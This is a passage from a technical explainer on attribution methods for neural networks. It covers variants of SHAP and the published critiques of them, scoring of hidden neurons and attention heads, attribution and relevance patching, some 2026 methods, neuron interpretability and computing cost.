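The difference is often smaller than in this example. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, while SHAP divides it into 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the 5-to-1 split from integrated gradients a bit more principled here, but don't clearly favor either method for the min function. In practice, the choice can also depend on whether a feature can take intermediate values. A pixel can be half as bright, but a patient either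 has a diagnosis or doesn't, so it is more natural to switch the diagnosis directly between its baseline and actual value, as SHAP does. SHAP also works for models without gradients, such as decision trees.

### Three ways to fill in missing features

SHAP gives every coalition of features a value by keeping the same network and filling in the missing inputs. Some older methods for linear regression instead trained a separate model for every coalition. Doing this with neural networks would take 1,024 networks for ten features, and the attributions would describe all of them together rather than the network being explained.

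Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, set out the three main value functions in a common notation. Here x is the input to explain, x′ is a baseline, z is an example drawn from the data, and the subscript "rest" means the features outside S:

- **Baseline SHAP:** v(S) = F(x_S, x′_rest). Missing features take their baseline values.
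- **Interventional SHAP:** v(S) = average over z of F(x_S, z_rest). Missing features take the values of a randomly drawn example, whatever the present features are.
- **Conditional SHAP:** v(S) = average of F(z) over examples z with z_S = x_S. Missing features take values only from examples that match the input on the features in S.

Suppose a model uses age and income to make a prediction for a 20-year-old, and the coalition contains only age. Interventional SHAP fills in incomes from the whole population, including those of executives and pensioners. Conditional SHAP uses only the incomes of other 20-year-olds.

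Interventional SHAP averages baseline SHAP over many baselines, much as expected gradients averages integrated gradients. For the min function at (1, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives (½, ½) and the baseline (4, 1) gives (−1, 1). If the data consist of these two examples in equal numbers, interventional SHAP gives (−0.25, 0.75). Expected gradients gave (−0.1, 0.6). Both pairs add up to 0.5, the output minus its average.

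Interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values when features are statistically independent, but features in most real data aren't. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, then assumed independence to make the calculation practical, which turned it into the interventional version. Marzouk and colleagues note that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, two widely used algorithms, typically compute interventional values. A published "SHAP value" may therefore not match Lundberg and Lee's definition.

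### A feature that copies another

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very simple model to show how far the versions can differ. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. In the data, x2 is always a copy of x1, and both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1), the coalitions have these values:

| Features present | Baseline (0, 0) | Interventional | Conditional |
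|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attributions of x1 and x2** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

Interventional and conditional SHAP differ only when x2 is present and x1 is missing. Interventional SHAP draws x1 at random, so the average output stays at 0.5. Conditional SHAP draws x1 from examples where x2 is 1, and x1 is also 1 in all of those examples, so the average output is 1.

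Under interventional SHAP, x1 adds 0.5 in either order and x2 adds nothing. Under conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25.

The conditional result seems to break the dummy axiom, because x2 never affects the output of the model f. Janzing and colleagues explain that the Shapley value satisfies the axiom for v, which x2 does affect. Someone who relies on SHAP's axioms probably wants them to hold for f.

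### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version with a causal argument. They distinguish a real property, such as a person's income, from the number entered into the model. A person's real income may depend on their age, but anyone can change the age entered into the model without changing the income entered. An explanation of the model concerns the effects of these inputs, so the missing inputs should keep their usual distribution whatever values the others take. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right but their definition was wrong, and researchers who try to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates make it worse.

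They also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors. They took each feature's weight times its distance from its average as the correct answer, and interventional SHAP came much closer to it. This is weak evidence, because for a linear model that formula is the definition of interventional SHAP, so the case for interventional SHAP depends on the causal argument.

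Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional SHAP also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness audit, such a result could wrongly suggest that a model uses a forbidden feature.

A feature's conditional attribution can also fall when an increase in that feature raises the output. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function 100x + y, with data that contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. The attribution of y drops from about 16 at (1, 0) to about −8 at (1, 1), although the output rises by 1. In these data, y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so the attribution of y at (1, 0) includes part of the large effect of x.

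Sparse data cause a more practical difficulty. If a patient's exact blood pressure appears nowhere else in the data, that patient is the only example that matches it. When every feature value is unique, the first feature in each order accounts for the whole difference from the average, so all features get equal attributions. In the diabetes data, a tiny amount of random noise was enough to give sex and body mass index identical attributions. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the results then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

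Sundararajan and Najmi prefer baseline SHAP. They prove that, under minor technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies five properties stated in terms of the model's own function. These are linearity, dummy, symmetry, invariance to units, and the property that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. If proportionality replaces the last property, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all five. Users can also choose a baseline to suit the purpose of an explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that only features the applicant can change receive credit.

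One of Sundararajan and Najmi's objections also applies to interventional SHAP. Suppose a model adds two independent features, x1 and x2, each of which is either 1 or 2. Feature x1 is 2 in half of the cases, and x2 is 2 in 90% of them. When both are 2, x1 receives an attribution of 0.5 and x2 receives 0.1, although they play identical roles in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the result is sensible, because the attributions explain a departure from the average and x1 is further from its average.

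In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that the best version of SHAP depends on its purpose. They recommend interventional SHAP for explaining a particular model and conditional SHAP for learning about the world from data, and they offer an experiment for each.

The loan experiment used a model that predicts whether borrowers on a lending website will default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. As they acknowledge, this follows from the mathematics. The model is linear in the log odds of default, so setting a feature to its average removes exactly its interventional SHAP value from the log odds. The experiment still shows why interventional values suit an applicant who wants to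 know which numbers drove the decision.

For the biological experiment, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a linear model that tends to select only one gene from a correlated group. When they ranked genes by average SHAP value, conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did, because it also gives credit to correlated genes that the model leaves out. But interventional SHAP reflected the correlations better when they used a type of linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Changing the model can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the value function.

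Credit for unused features can be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model without body mass index to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people in a US health survey. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features that the model used, such as waist size. This effect could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for race or sex after its developers removed those features, though Chen and colleagues note that simply checking correlations might work equally well.

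Their distinction settles much of the dispute, but attributions that are true to the data may not identify causes. In the copied-feature example, conditional SHAP gives x1 and x2 0.25 each because nothing in the data separates them, even if only one of them caused the outcome. *Causal Integrated Gradients* has a similar goal but requires a causal graph, because the data alone may not show which feature is the cause.

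### Inputs that never occur

Interventional SHAP has a weakness too, because it can run the model on inputs that never occur in the data, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the copied-feature example. The model's outputs on those inputs are clear because its formula is simple, but a trained network may behave erratically on combinations of feature values that were not in its training data.

Suppose three models compute x1, x2, and the average of the two. They give the same output for every input in the data, because x1 and x2 are always equal. At (1, 1), the attributions are:

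| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x2 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Interventional SHAP correctly gives the three formulas different attributions, which matters to anyone who might change one input alone. But these differences come entirely from impossible inputs. Conditional SHAP depends only on how a model behaves on real inputs, so it gives all three formulas the same attributions.

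Baseline SHAP creates unrealistic inputs too. With a black baseline, it turns some of a photograph's pixels black and leaves the rest unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that integrated gradients instead produces darker versions of the whole photograph, which are likely to be more realistic.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar et al. (2020) call the choice of value function a catch-22. They describe a model whose third feature, x3, is always the product of x1 and x2. Computing the interventional value for x1 and x2 requires keeping both fixed and replacing x3 with values that contradict them. The model has learned little about such inputs, but its outputs on them affect the explanation of an ordinary input. Conditional SHAP avoids this problem but requires a second model of how all the features relate to each other, and errors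 in that model also affect the attributions.

### Redundant features and the limits of averaging

Even perfect conditional estimates would leave another problem that Kumar and colleagues describe, which is that the attributions depend on which features count as players. Suppose a model outputs 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and that A and B are independent and each equal to 1 half the time. At (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives each 0.375. Now add a feature C that is always a copy of B:

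| Features | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.375 | 0.375 | – | 0.75 |
| A, B and C | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 |

The outputs are the same as before, but B has lost more than half its credit. B and C together have 0.333, less than B had alone, and A has gained the difference. If B were a sensitive feature such as race and C a perfect stand-in for it, two auditors could report different results for effectively the same model. Kumar and colleagues also cite research in which people built models whose SHAP values conceal a bias.

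In 2019, Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called asymmetric Shapley values, which averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, then B always comes before C, which leaves three possible orders. C receives nothing, and B receives the 0.333 that the two had shared. But A keeps its 0.417, so adding the copy still shifts credit from B to A. Kumar and colleagues object that the results of such a method depend heavily on what the user knows about causes. Treating B and C as a single player would restore 0.375 for A and 0.375 for the pair, but real features are rarely perfect copies, so someone would have to decide how much correlation justifies merging them.

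Kumar and colleagues' next objection, which applies to every value function, concerns additivity. This standard axiom of the Shapley value requires the attributions for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the attributions for each. It suits models that add up separate effects. But when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, the average output is zero unless all of them are present. SHAP then gives every feature the same attribution, even if one has the value 10 and another has the value 0.1. An equal split is as defensible here as for the min function, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which feature is unusual.

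Increasing a feature that has a positive SHAP value can reduce the output. Kumar and colleagues use the function 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so x has a SHAP value of 2, but 2 is the highest possible output, so any change to x would reduce it. SHAP values explain a difference from the average output, and sometimes no input produces that average. In the copied-feature example, the average is 0.5, but the model outputs only 0 or 1.

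Chen and colleagues replied to Kumar and colleagues that the two value functions suit different purposes, so having to choose between them is not a critical flaw. This answers the charge that SHAP is incoherent because it has several versions, but it does not resolve the problems with redundant features, multiplication and advice about what to change. Those problems are good reasons to compare SHAP values only for the same set of features, and to test a proposed change by running the model.

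### Irrelevant features with the larger share

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more radical criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, using a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any one member were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, and show that exact Shapley values often give it some.

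Their clearest example is in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). It has two features, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

At (1, 1) the output is 3. Setting x1 to 1 guarantees this output by itself, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. The coalition values are 2.5 with no features, 3 with x1, 3.5 with x2, and 3 with both. Adding x1 first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it second lowers it by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding x2 first raises the average by 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5 even though it is irrelevant.

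Interventional and conditional SHAP agree here because the features are independent, so choosing between them would not help. Huang and Marques-Silva report finding even more such cases in their first experiments with baselines.

They also checked models built from published data, counting the predictions in which an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, this happened for 151 of 768 possible inputs, or 19.7%. The share was 16.8% in a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, and it ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% in five models of another type, called decision diagrams. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they constructed examples for yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many variables. The tested models were small because exact Shapley values are hard to compute for large ones, so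 the percentages may not apply to neural networks.

One objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Before this dispute, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had treated Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as two equally valid kinds of explanation. In the example, x2 = 1 rules out an output of 0, which is a reason to expect more than the average of 2.5. The dummy axiom doesn't require x2's Shapley value to be zero, because x2 changes the output whenever x1 is 0.

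Huang and Marques-Silva respond that no reasonable definition of importance could assign 0 to the feature that determines the prediction and 0.5 to one that can't change it. They add that the smallest changes that flip a prediction never involve irrelevant features. They also quote a claim, made in 2010 in an early argument for Shapley explanations, that a feature with no influence on a prediction would receive zero. Their examples refute that claim if "influence" means influence on the prediction being explained, but they don't refute the narrower claim that SHAP divides up the difference between an output and the average output.

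One weakness of the example is that Huang and Marques-Silva present the outputs 0, 3 and 4 as classes, and the numbering of classes is usually arbitrary. If the same three classes were numbered 0, 2 and 1, x1 would receive 0.625 and x2 only 0.125. The result is more convincing if the outputs are quantities, such as prices. This weakness doesn't affect the two decision trees, which have only two classes.

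Later work in the same line of research attributes these results to the value function and keeps the Shapley value. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) lists properties a value function needs to avoid them, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a new value function inspired by games about voting power. A simple rule of this kind gives a coalition the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature example, x1 then receives 1 and x2 receives 0, as Huang and Marques-Silva wanted. But *Towards trustable SHAP scores* concludes that its proposed value functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones. With the simple rule, the attributions also add up to 1 whatever the model's output is, so they no longer account for how far a price or a risk score lies above the average.

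## Credit for neurons and other internal parts

LRP, integrated gradients and Shapley values can all score hidden neurons as well as inputs. LRP needs no extra work for this, because it already gives every neuron a relevance score as it passes relevance back to the inputs.

Integrated gradients needs a small extension called conductance, which Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron* (2019). The inputs still move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to their actual values x. As they move, the activation hⱼ of hidden neuron j changes too. Conductance multiplies each small change in hⱼ by the gradient of the output with respect to hⱼ, and adds up the results:

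Conductanceⱼ = ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂hⱼ × dhⱼ/dα at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

If no connection bypasses a layer, the conductances of its neurons add up to F(x) − F(x′), so completeness holds for the layer.

To apply Shapley values to a layer, the user treats its neurons as the players. The value of a coalition is the network's output when the neurons in the coalition keep their activations for the input and the others are set to their activations for the baseline. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ coalitions, so exact values are practical only for very small layers.

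### The hidden neurons of networks A and B

Networks A and B both compute min(x1, x2) by subtracting the activation of their second hidden neuron from that of their first. At the input (1, 3), these activations are 1 and 0 in network A, and 3 and 2 in network B. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients, SHAP and LRP with the basic rule all give the two neurons credits of 1 and 0 in network A, and 3 and −2 in network B.

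For conductance in network B, the first neuron's activation rises from 0 to 3 along the line, with a gradient of 1, and the second's rises from 0 to 2, with a gradient of −1. For Shapley values, the first neuron alone produces an output of 3, the second alone produces −2, and both together produce 1. The first therefore adds 3 and the second adds −2, whichever is added first.

The methods agree because the output is a plain difference between the two activations. If a later layer instead took the minimum of two activations, Shapley values and conductance could disagree, as SHAP and integrated gradients do for inputs. The baseline matters for neurons too:

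| Baseline | Network | First neuron | Second neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | B | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| (4, 1) | A | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | B | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Implementation invariance is a reasonable demand for inputs, because networks A and B have the same inputs. It makes no sense for hidden neurons, because network A has no neuron that plays the same role as network B's second neuron. Credit for neurons has to depend on the implementation, which is what someone asking about neurons wants to know. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves network A's output at 1 but raises network B's from 1 to 3, which matches the neurons' scores of 0 and −2. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 fails this check because it gives network B's second neuron no relevance, wrongly suggesting that removing the neuron would change nothing.

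Researchers also score larger parts, such as attention heads, the units within a transformer's attention layer that each have their own queries, keys and values. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used LRP to rank the heads that process the source sentence in translation models, and found that a few heads in each layer had much more relevance than the rest. They then trained a separate mechanism to switch heads off. With 38 of its 48 heads off, an English–Russian model scored only 0.15 points lower on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality. The last heads to be switched off had clear roles, such as attending to the neighboring word, and LRP had ranked many of them highly. This supports the ranking, although the model kept training as heads were removed, so the remaining heads could have learned to do some of what the removed ones had done.

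### Attribution patching

A more direct test is activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it has on a contrasting input. A common example is the indirect object task. A language model reads "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to" and should continue with "John". In the contrasting prompt the two names swap roles, so the right answer is "Mary". Activation patching has three steps:

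1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, overwriting one component's activation with its value from the contrasting prompt.
3. Record the change in the output, such as the difference between the logits of the two names.

This measures a real effect, but every component needs its own run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once:

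Estimated effect = (activation on the contrasting prompt − activation on the original) × gradient

The formula uses the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, computed on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component in the model. The formula is gradient times input applied to an internal part, with the activation on the contrasting prompt as the baseline. The sign is reversed because the formula estimates the effect of removing the original activation.

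Attribution patching therefore has the same problems as the gradient. If an activation h affects the output through the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − h), the estimated effect of changing h from 2 to 0 is zero because of saturation. Changing h from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the estimate is 2. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports a similar pattern for neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The linear estimate picked out candidate neurons well but overestimated the effect of larger changes.

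Normalisation layers cause another error. Consider a simplified layer that divides a vector by its length. The vector (4, 3) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the output is the first of these numbers, and patching replaces the 4:

| New value | Real change in output | Gradient estimate | Estimate with the length held at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.48 | −0.22 | −0.60 |
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.29 | −0.80 |
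| −4 | −1.60 | −0.58 | −1.60 |

Decreasing the 4 slightly also shortens the vector, which offsets most of the effect on the output. The gradient estimate is far too small because it applies this offset at the same rate to changes of any size. Holding the length constant gives a better estimate here, and an exact one if the new vector is as long as the old one.

### Two corrections: integrated gradients and RelP

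Integrated gradients corrects the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the two activations. If only the component's own activation changes, the result equals the real effect of replacing it, but each component needs separate runs. A faster version moves the whole input from one prompt to the other and scores every component from the same passes. Because all the components change together, each score is a share of their joint effect and may differ from the effect of replacing that component alone. This version usually multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change, while conductance multiplies each gradient by the change at that step, so the two can give different scores when an activation changes unevenly.

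Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass and change what it computes. LRP's relevance for a component equals its activation times a coefficient that collects the effects of all the layers above. Relevance patching (RelP) uses this coefficient in place of the gradient:

Estimated effect = (activation on the contrasting prompt − activation on the original) × LRP coefficient

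RelP's backward pass treats attention weights and the standard deviations in normalisation layers as constants, as CP-LRP does. Like LRP's basic rule, it also replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of output to input. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. At an input of −1, its output is −0.16 and its slope is −0.08. Replacing the input with 0 raises the output by 0.16. Using the slope gives a predicted fall of 0.08, while using the ratio, 0.16, gives the correct rise. The ratio is exact only when the replacement value is zero, and it doesn't fix saturation, so RelP also estimates no effect for replacing an h of 2 in 1 − ReLU(1 − h).

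Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and RelP with real replacements in eight language models, using 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect object task. RelP matched the real effects better across the models. The gap was widest for the residual stream (the running total of what the layers have added to a token's vector) and the outputs of the MLP blocks, which contain a transformer's neurons. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real replacements was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

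This large improvement was measured on prompts from a few sentence templates, and the comparison added up the scores within each MLP output, so it doesn't show that RelP is equally accurate for single neurons. In a separate experiment on subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, RelP and integrated gradients found about equally faithful sets of internal features, and RelP needed fewer passes.

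A method that matched activation patching perfectly would still have the weakness of leave-one-out. If two attention heads can each supply the right name, replacing only one of them changes the output little, so both seem unimportant.

### Three methods from 2026

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method, LTP, that scores a model's components without a contrasting prompt. A language model computes a word's logit as the dot product of its final vector and a fixed vector for that word. LTP carries the word's vector backward through the layers while holding the recorded activations fixed. At each point in the network, this gives the direction that would raise the word's logit, and a component's score depends on how far its output points that way. The backward pass gives equal weight to paths that carry content, such as the values in attention,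 and paths that control how much content gets through, such as the queries and keys.

Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the attention heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured the probability of the correct word when they kept only the top-ranked components, and again when they removed only those. The score is the average gap between these two probabilities, as a percentage of the full model's probability.

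| Ranking | Factual sentences | Indirect object task |
|---|---|---|
| LTP | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads by strength of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

LTP beat attribution patching on both tasks, but simply ranking heads by activation did better than LTP on the indirect object task. Scores can exceed 100 because some components work against the correct answer, and leaving them out makes the model more confident than the full model. A high score therefore partly reflects leaving out components that the full model uses.

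Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP's scores for all 1,024 heads with the effects of real replacements on the indirect object task. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was close to random. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905. LTP is thus fairly reliable for finding the heads that matter on this task. The comparison did not include neurons.

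*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, June 2026) studies how information flows within a single layer. Its method, Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, first divides the credit for each attention head's output among the tokens, then divides the credit for the layer's output among the heads. Because both outputs are vectors, the method attributes each one's distance from its baseline value. Multiplying a token's share of each head's output by that head's share of the layer's output, then adding up over the heads, gives the token's share of the layer's output. Suzuki and colleagues compared these shares with integrated gradients for the layer as a whole.

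On 1,700 sentences and the 12-layer model BERT-base, the smallest average distance between the two lists of shares was 0.214. This occurred when the baseline for every token was the token whose new vector was being explained. With that baseline, a token's contribution to its own new vector is zero by definition in both lists, so part of the agreement is automatic. The choice of baseline mattered much more for attention than for the MLP block, where it changed the distance by about 0.001 at most. The test measures whether the method gives consistent results at two levels of detail, but it does not compare the scores with real replacements.

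Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September, train the scores instead of deriving them from a formula. All components start with equal scores, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random number k of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with larger values for higher scores.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, blending each component's activation with its value on the contrasting prompt. A mask value of 1 keeps the component's own activation, and 0 replaces it completely.
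4. Adjust the scores so that the model's output stays closer to the original answer.

Because k varies, the scores have to work for both small and large sets, and each set contains all the smaller ones. Arora and colleagues prove that after one training step the scores match, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients with their mean subtracted. Further training can then account for how the components work together. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the scores rank the components but don't divide the output among them, which means the method gives up completeness.

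Matryoshka attribution leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts of a model, replaces the rest with their values on a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the original difference between two logits remains. Parts that exactly preserved the full model's logit difference would score about 1, so a method can also raise its score by leaving out components that oppose the answer.

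Arora and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a second measure, which counts how often the model still scores the original answer higher and gives more weight to small sets. On that measure, their method did better than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others. They also found that the weaker gradient methods gave different results from the better ones for MLP blocks but not for attention heads. This fits the large errors that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found for MLP outputs.

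The same training can score weights if it blends the weights of two versions of a model instead of the activations from two prompts. In one experiment, resetting 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights to their pre-fine-tuning values removed a behavior that fine-tuning had added, with little change in the model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge.

### What a neuron's score means

A score measures how much a neuron contributed to an output, but not what it contributed. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a high score would not show which one mattered. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. Many researchers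 turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Attribution methods can score those features too, but the scores depend on how well the autoencoder approximates the original network.

Work in 2026 has made neurons look more promising. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis from preliminary audits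 and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Better tools and newer models have since raised the estimate considerably.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published a more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They grouped each neuron's activations by the other neurons that drive it and that use its output. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, though some were mixed. Using short written descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised Qwen's prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges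 and colleagues traced the connections between neurons with attribution tools, so errors in attribution could also affect their account of what neurons do.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The same neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs. One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a text is about who wrote the Gospel of John and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. A list of the texts that activate this neuron would look like a mixture, but its contribution is the same in both cases. A neuron always adds the same fixed vector, multiplied by its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).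 This favors interpreting a neuron's score using what the neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it.

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition occurs in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, and not in the MLP neurons. If so, scores for neurons should be easier to interpret than scores for single entries of the residual stream.

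An explanation based on neurons can be long even if each neuron is interpretable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token so that prediction error rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold, so a complete list of neuron scores for one token still gets longer as models grow.

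## How computing cost grows with the network and the input

The total computation for an attribution is the computation for one pass through the network multiplied by the number of passes. Each pass takes more computation when the network has more weights or the input is longer. The number of passes depends on the method and, for some methods, on the number of inputs.

A forward pass through a transformer uses each weight about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. A backward pass that only carries gradients or relevance down to the inputs costs about the same. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each pass takes

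2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10^13 operations

This estimate excludes the extra computation attention needs to compare every pair of tokens, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 1,000 tokens it adds only a few percent in a typical model of this size, but it matters for much longer prompts.

The methods differ far more in how many passes they need:

| Method | Passes | Operations | Time at 10^14 operations per second |
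|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3.2 × 10^13 | 0.3 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 100 forward, 100 backward | 3.2 × 10^15 | 32 seconds |
| Leave-one-out | 1,000 forward | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.7 minutes |
| Shapley sampling, 100 orderings | 100,000 forward | 1.6 × 10^18 | 4.4 hours |

Shapley sampling averages over a random sample of input orderings, and each ordering takes about one forward pass per input. Sundararajan and colleagues saw this as a practical objection to using Shapley values for images. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 inputs, so even one ordering takes about 10,000 calls to the network, while integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 calls in total.

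Doubling the size of the model doubles the compute in every row of the table. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the compute for LRP and integrated gradients, but quadruples it for leave-one-out and Shapley sampling, because they need twice as many passes and each pass is twice as long.

The table covers one output token. Explaining every token of a 500-token answer takes 500 backward passes with LRP and 50,000 with integrated gradients, or about 10^16 and 10^18 operations. The total for Shapley sampling rises only to about 2.4 × 10^18, because one forward pass over the prompt and the answer gives the logits for all 500 tokens. Its disadvantage against integrated gradients then almost disappears. Any method takes less computation if it explains a single number for the whole answer, such as its log-probability.

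### Memory

The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at two bytes each, whichever attribution method the user chooses. A backward pass also needs the stored activations from the forward pass, which take up more memory as the network gets deeper and the prompt gets longer. *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) describes a common remedy, gradient checkpointing, which stores activations for only some of the layers and recomputes the rest as needed. One implementation reduced memory use tenfold and increased computing time by 20%.

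Lee and Millan Arias measured 2.1 GB of memory for gradient times input on the image transformer where AttnLRP used 0.96 GB. GradSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients at random points between baselines and the input, used 8.6 GB. Integrated gradients needed more than the 12 GB available, so they could not measure its speed properly. Processing the points on the path one after another would take longer but need no more memory than a single gradient.

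Methods that use only forward passes can discard each layer's activations once the next layers have used them. They also work on models with secret weights, if the provider reveals output token probabilities.

### KernelSHAP

Shapley values estimated from random orderings are noisy. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), x1 adds either 0 or 1 depending on the order, and its Shapley value is ½. The typical error is 0.05 after 100 random orderings and 0.025 after 400. In general, halving the error takes four times as many passes.

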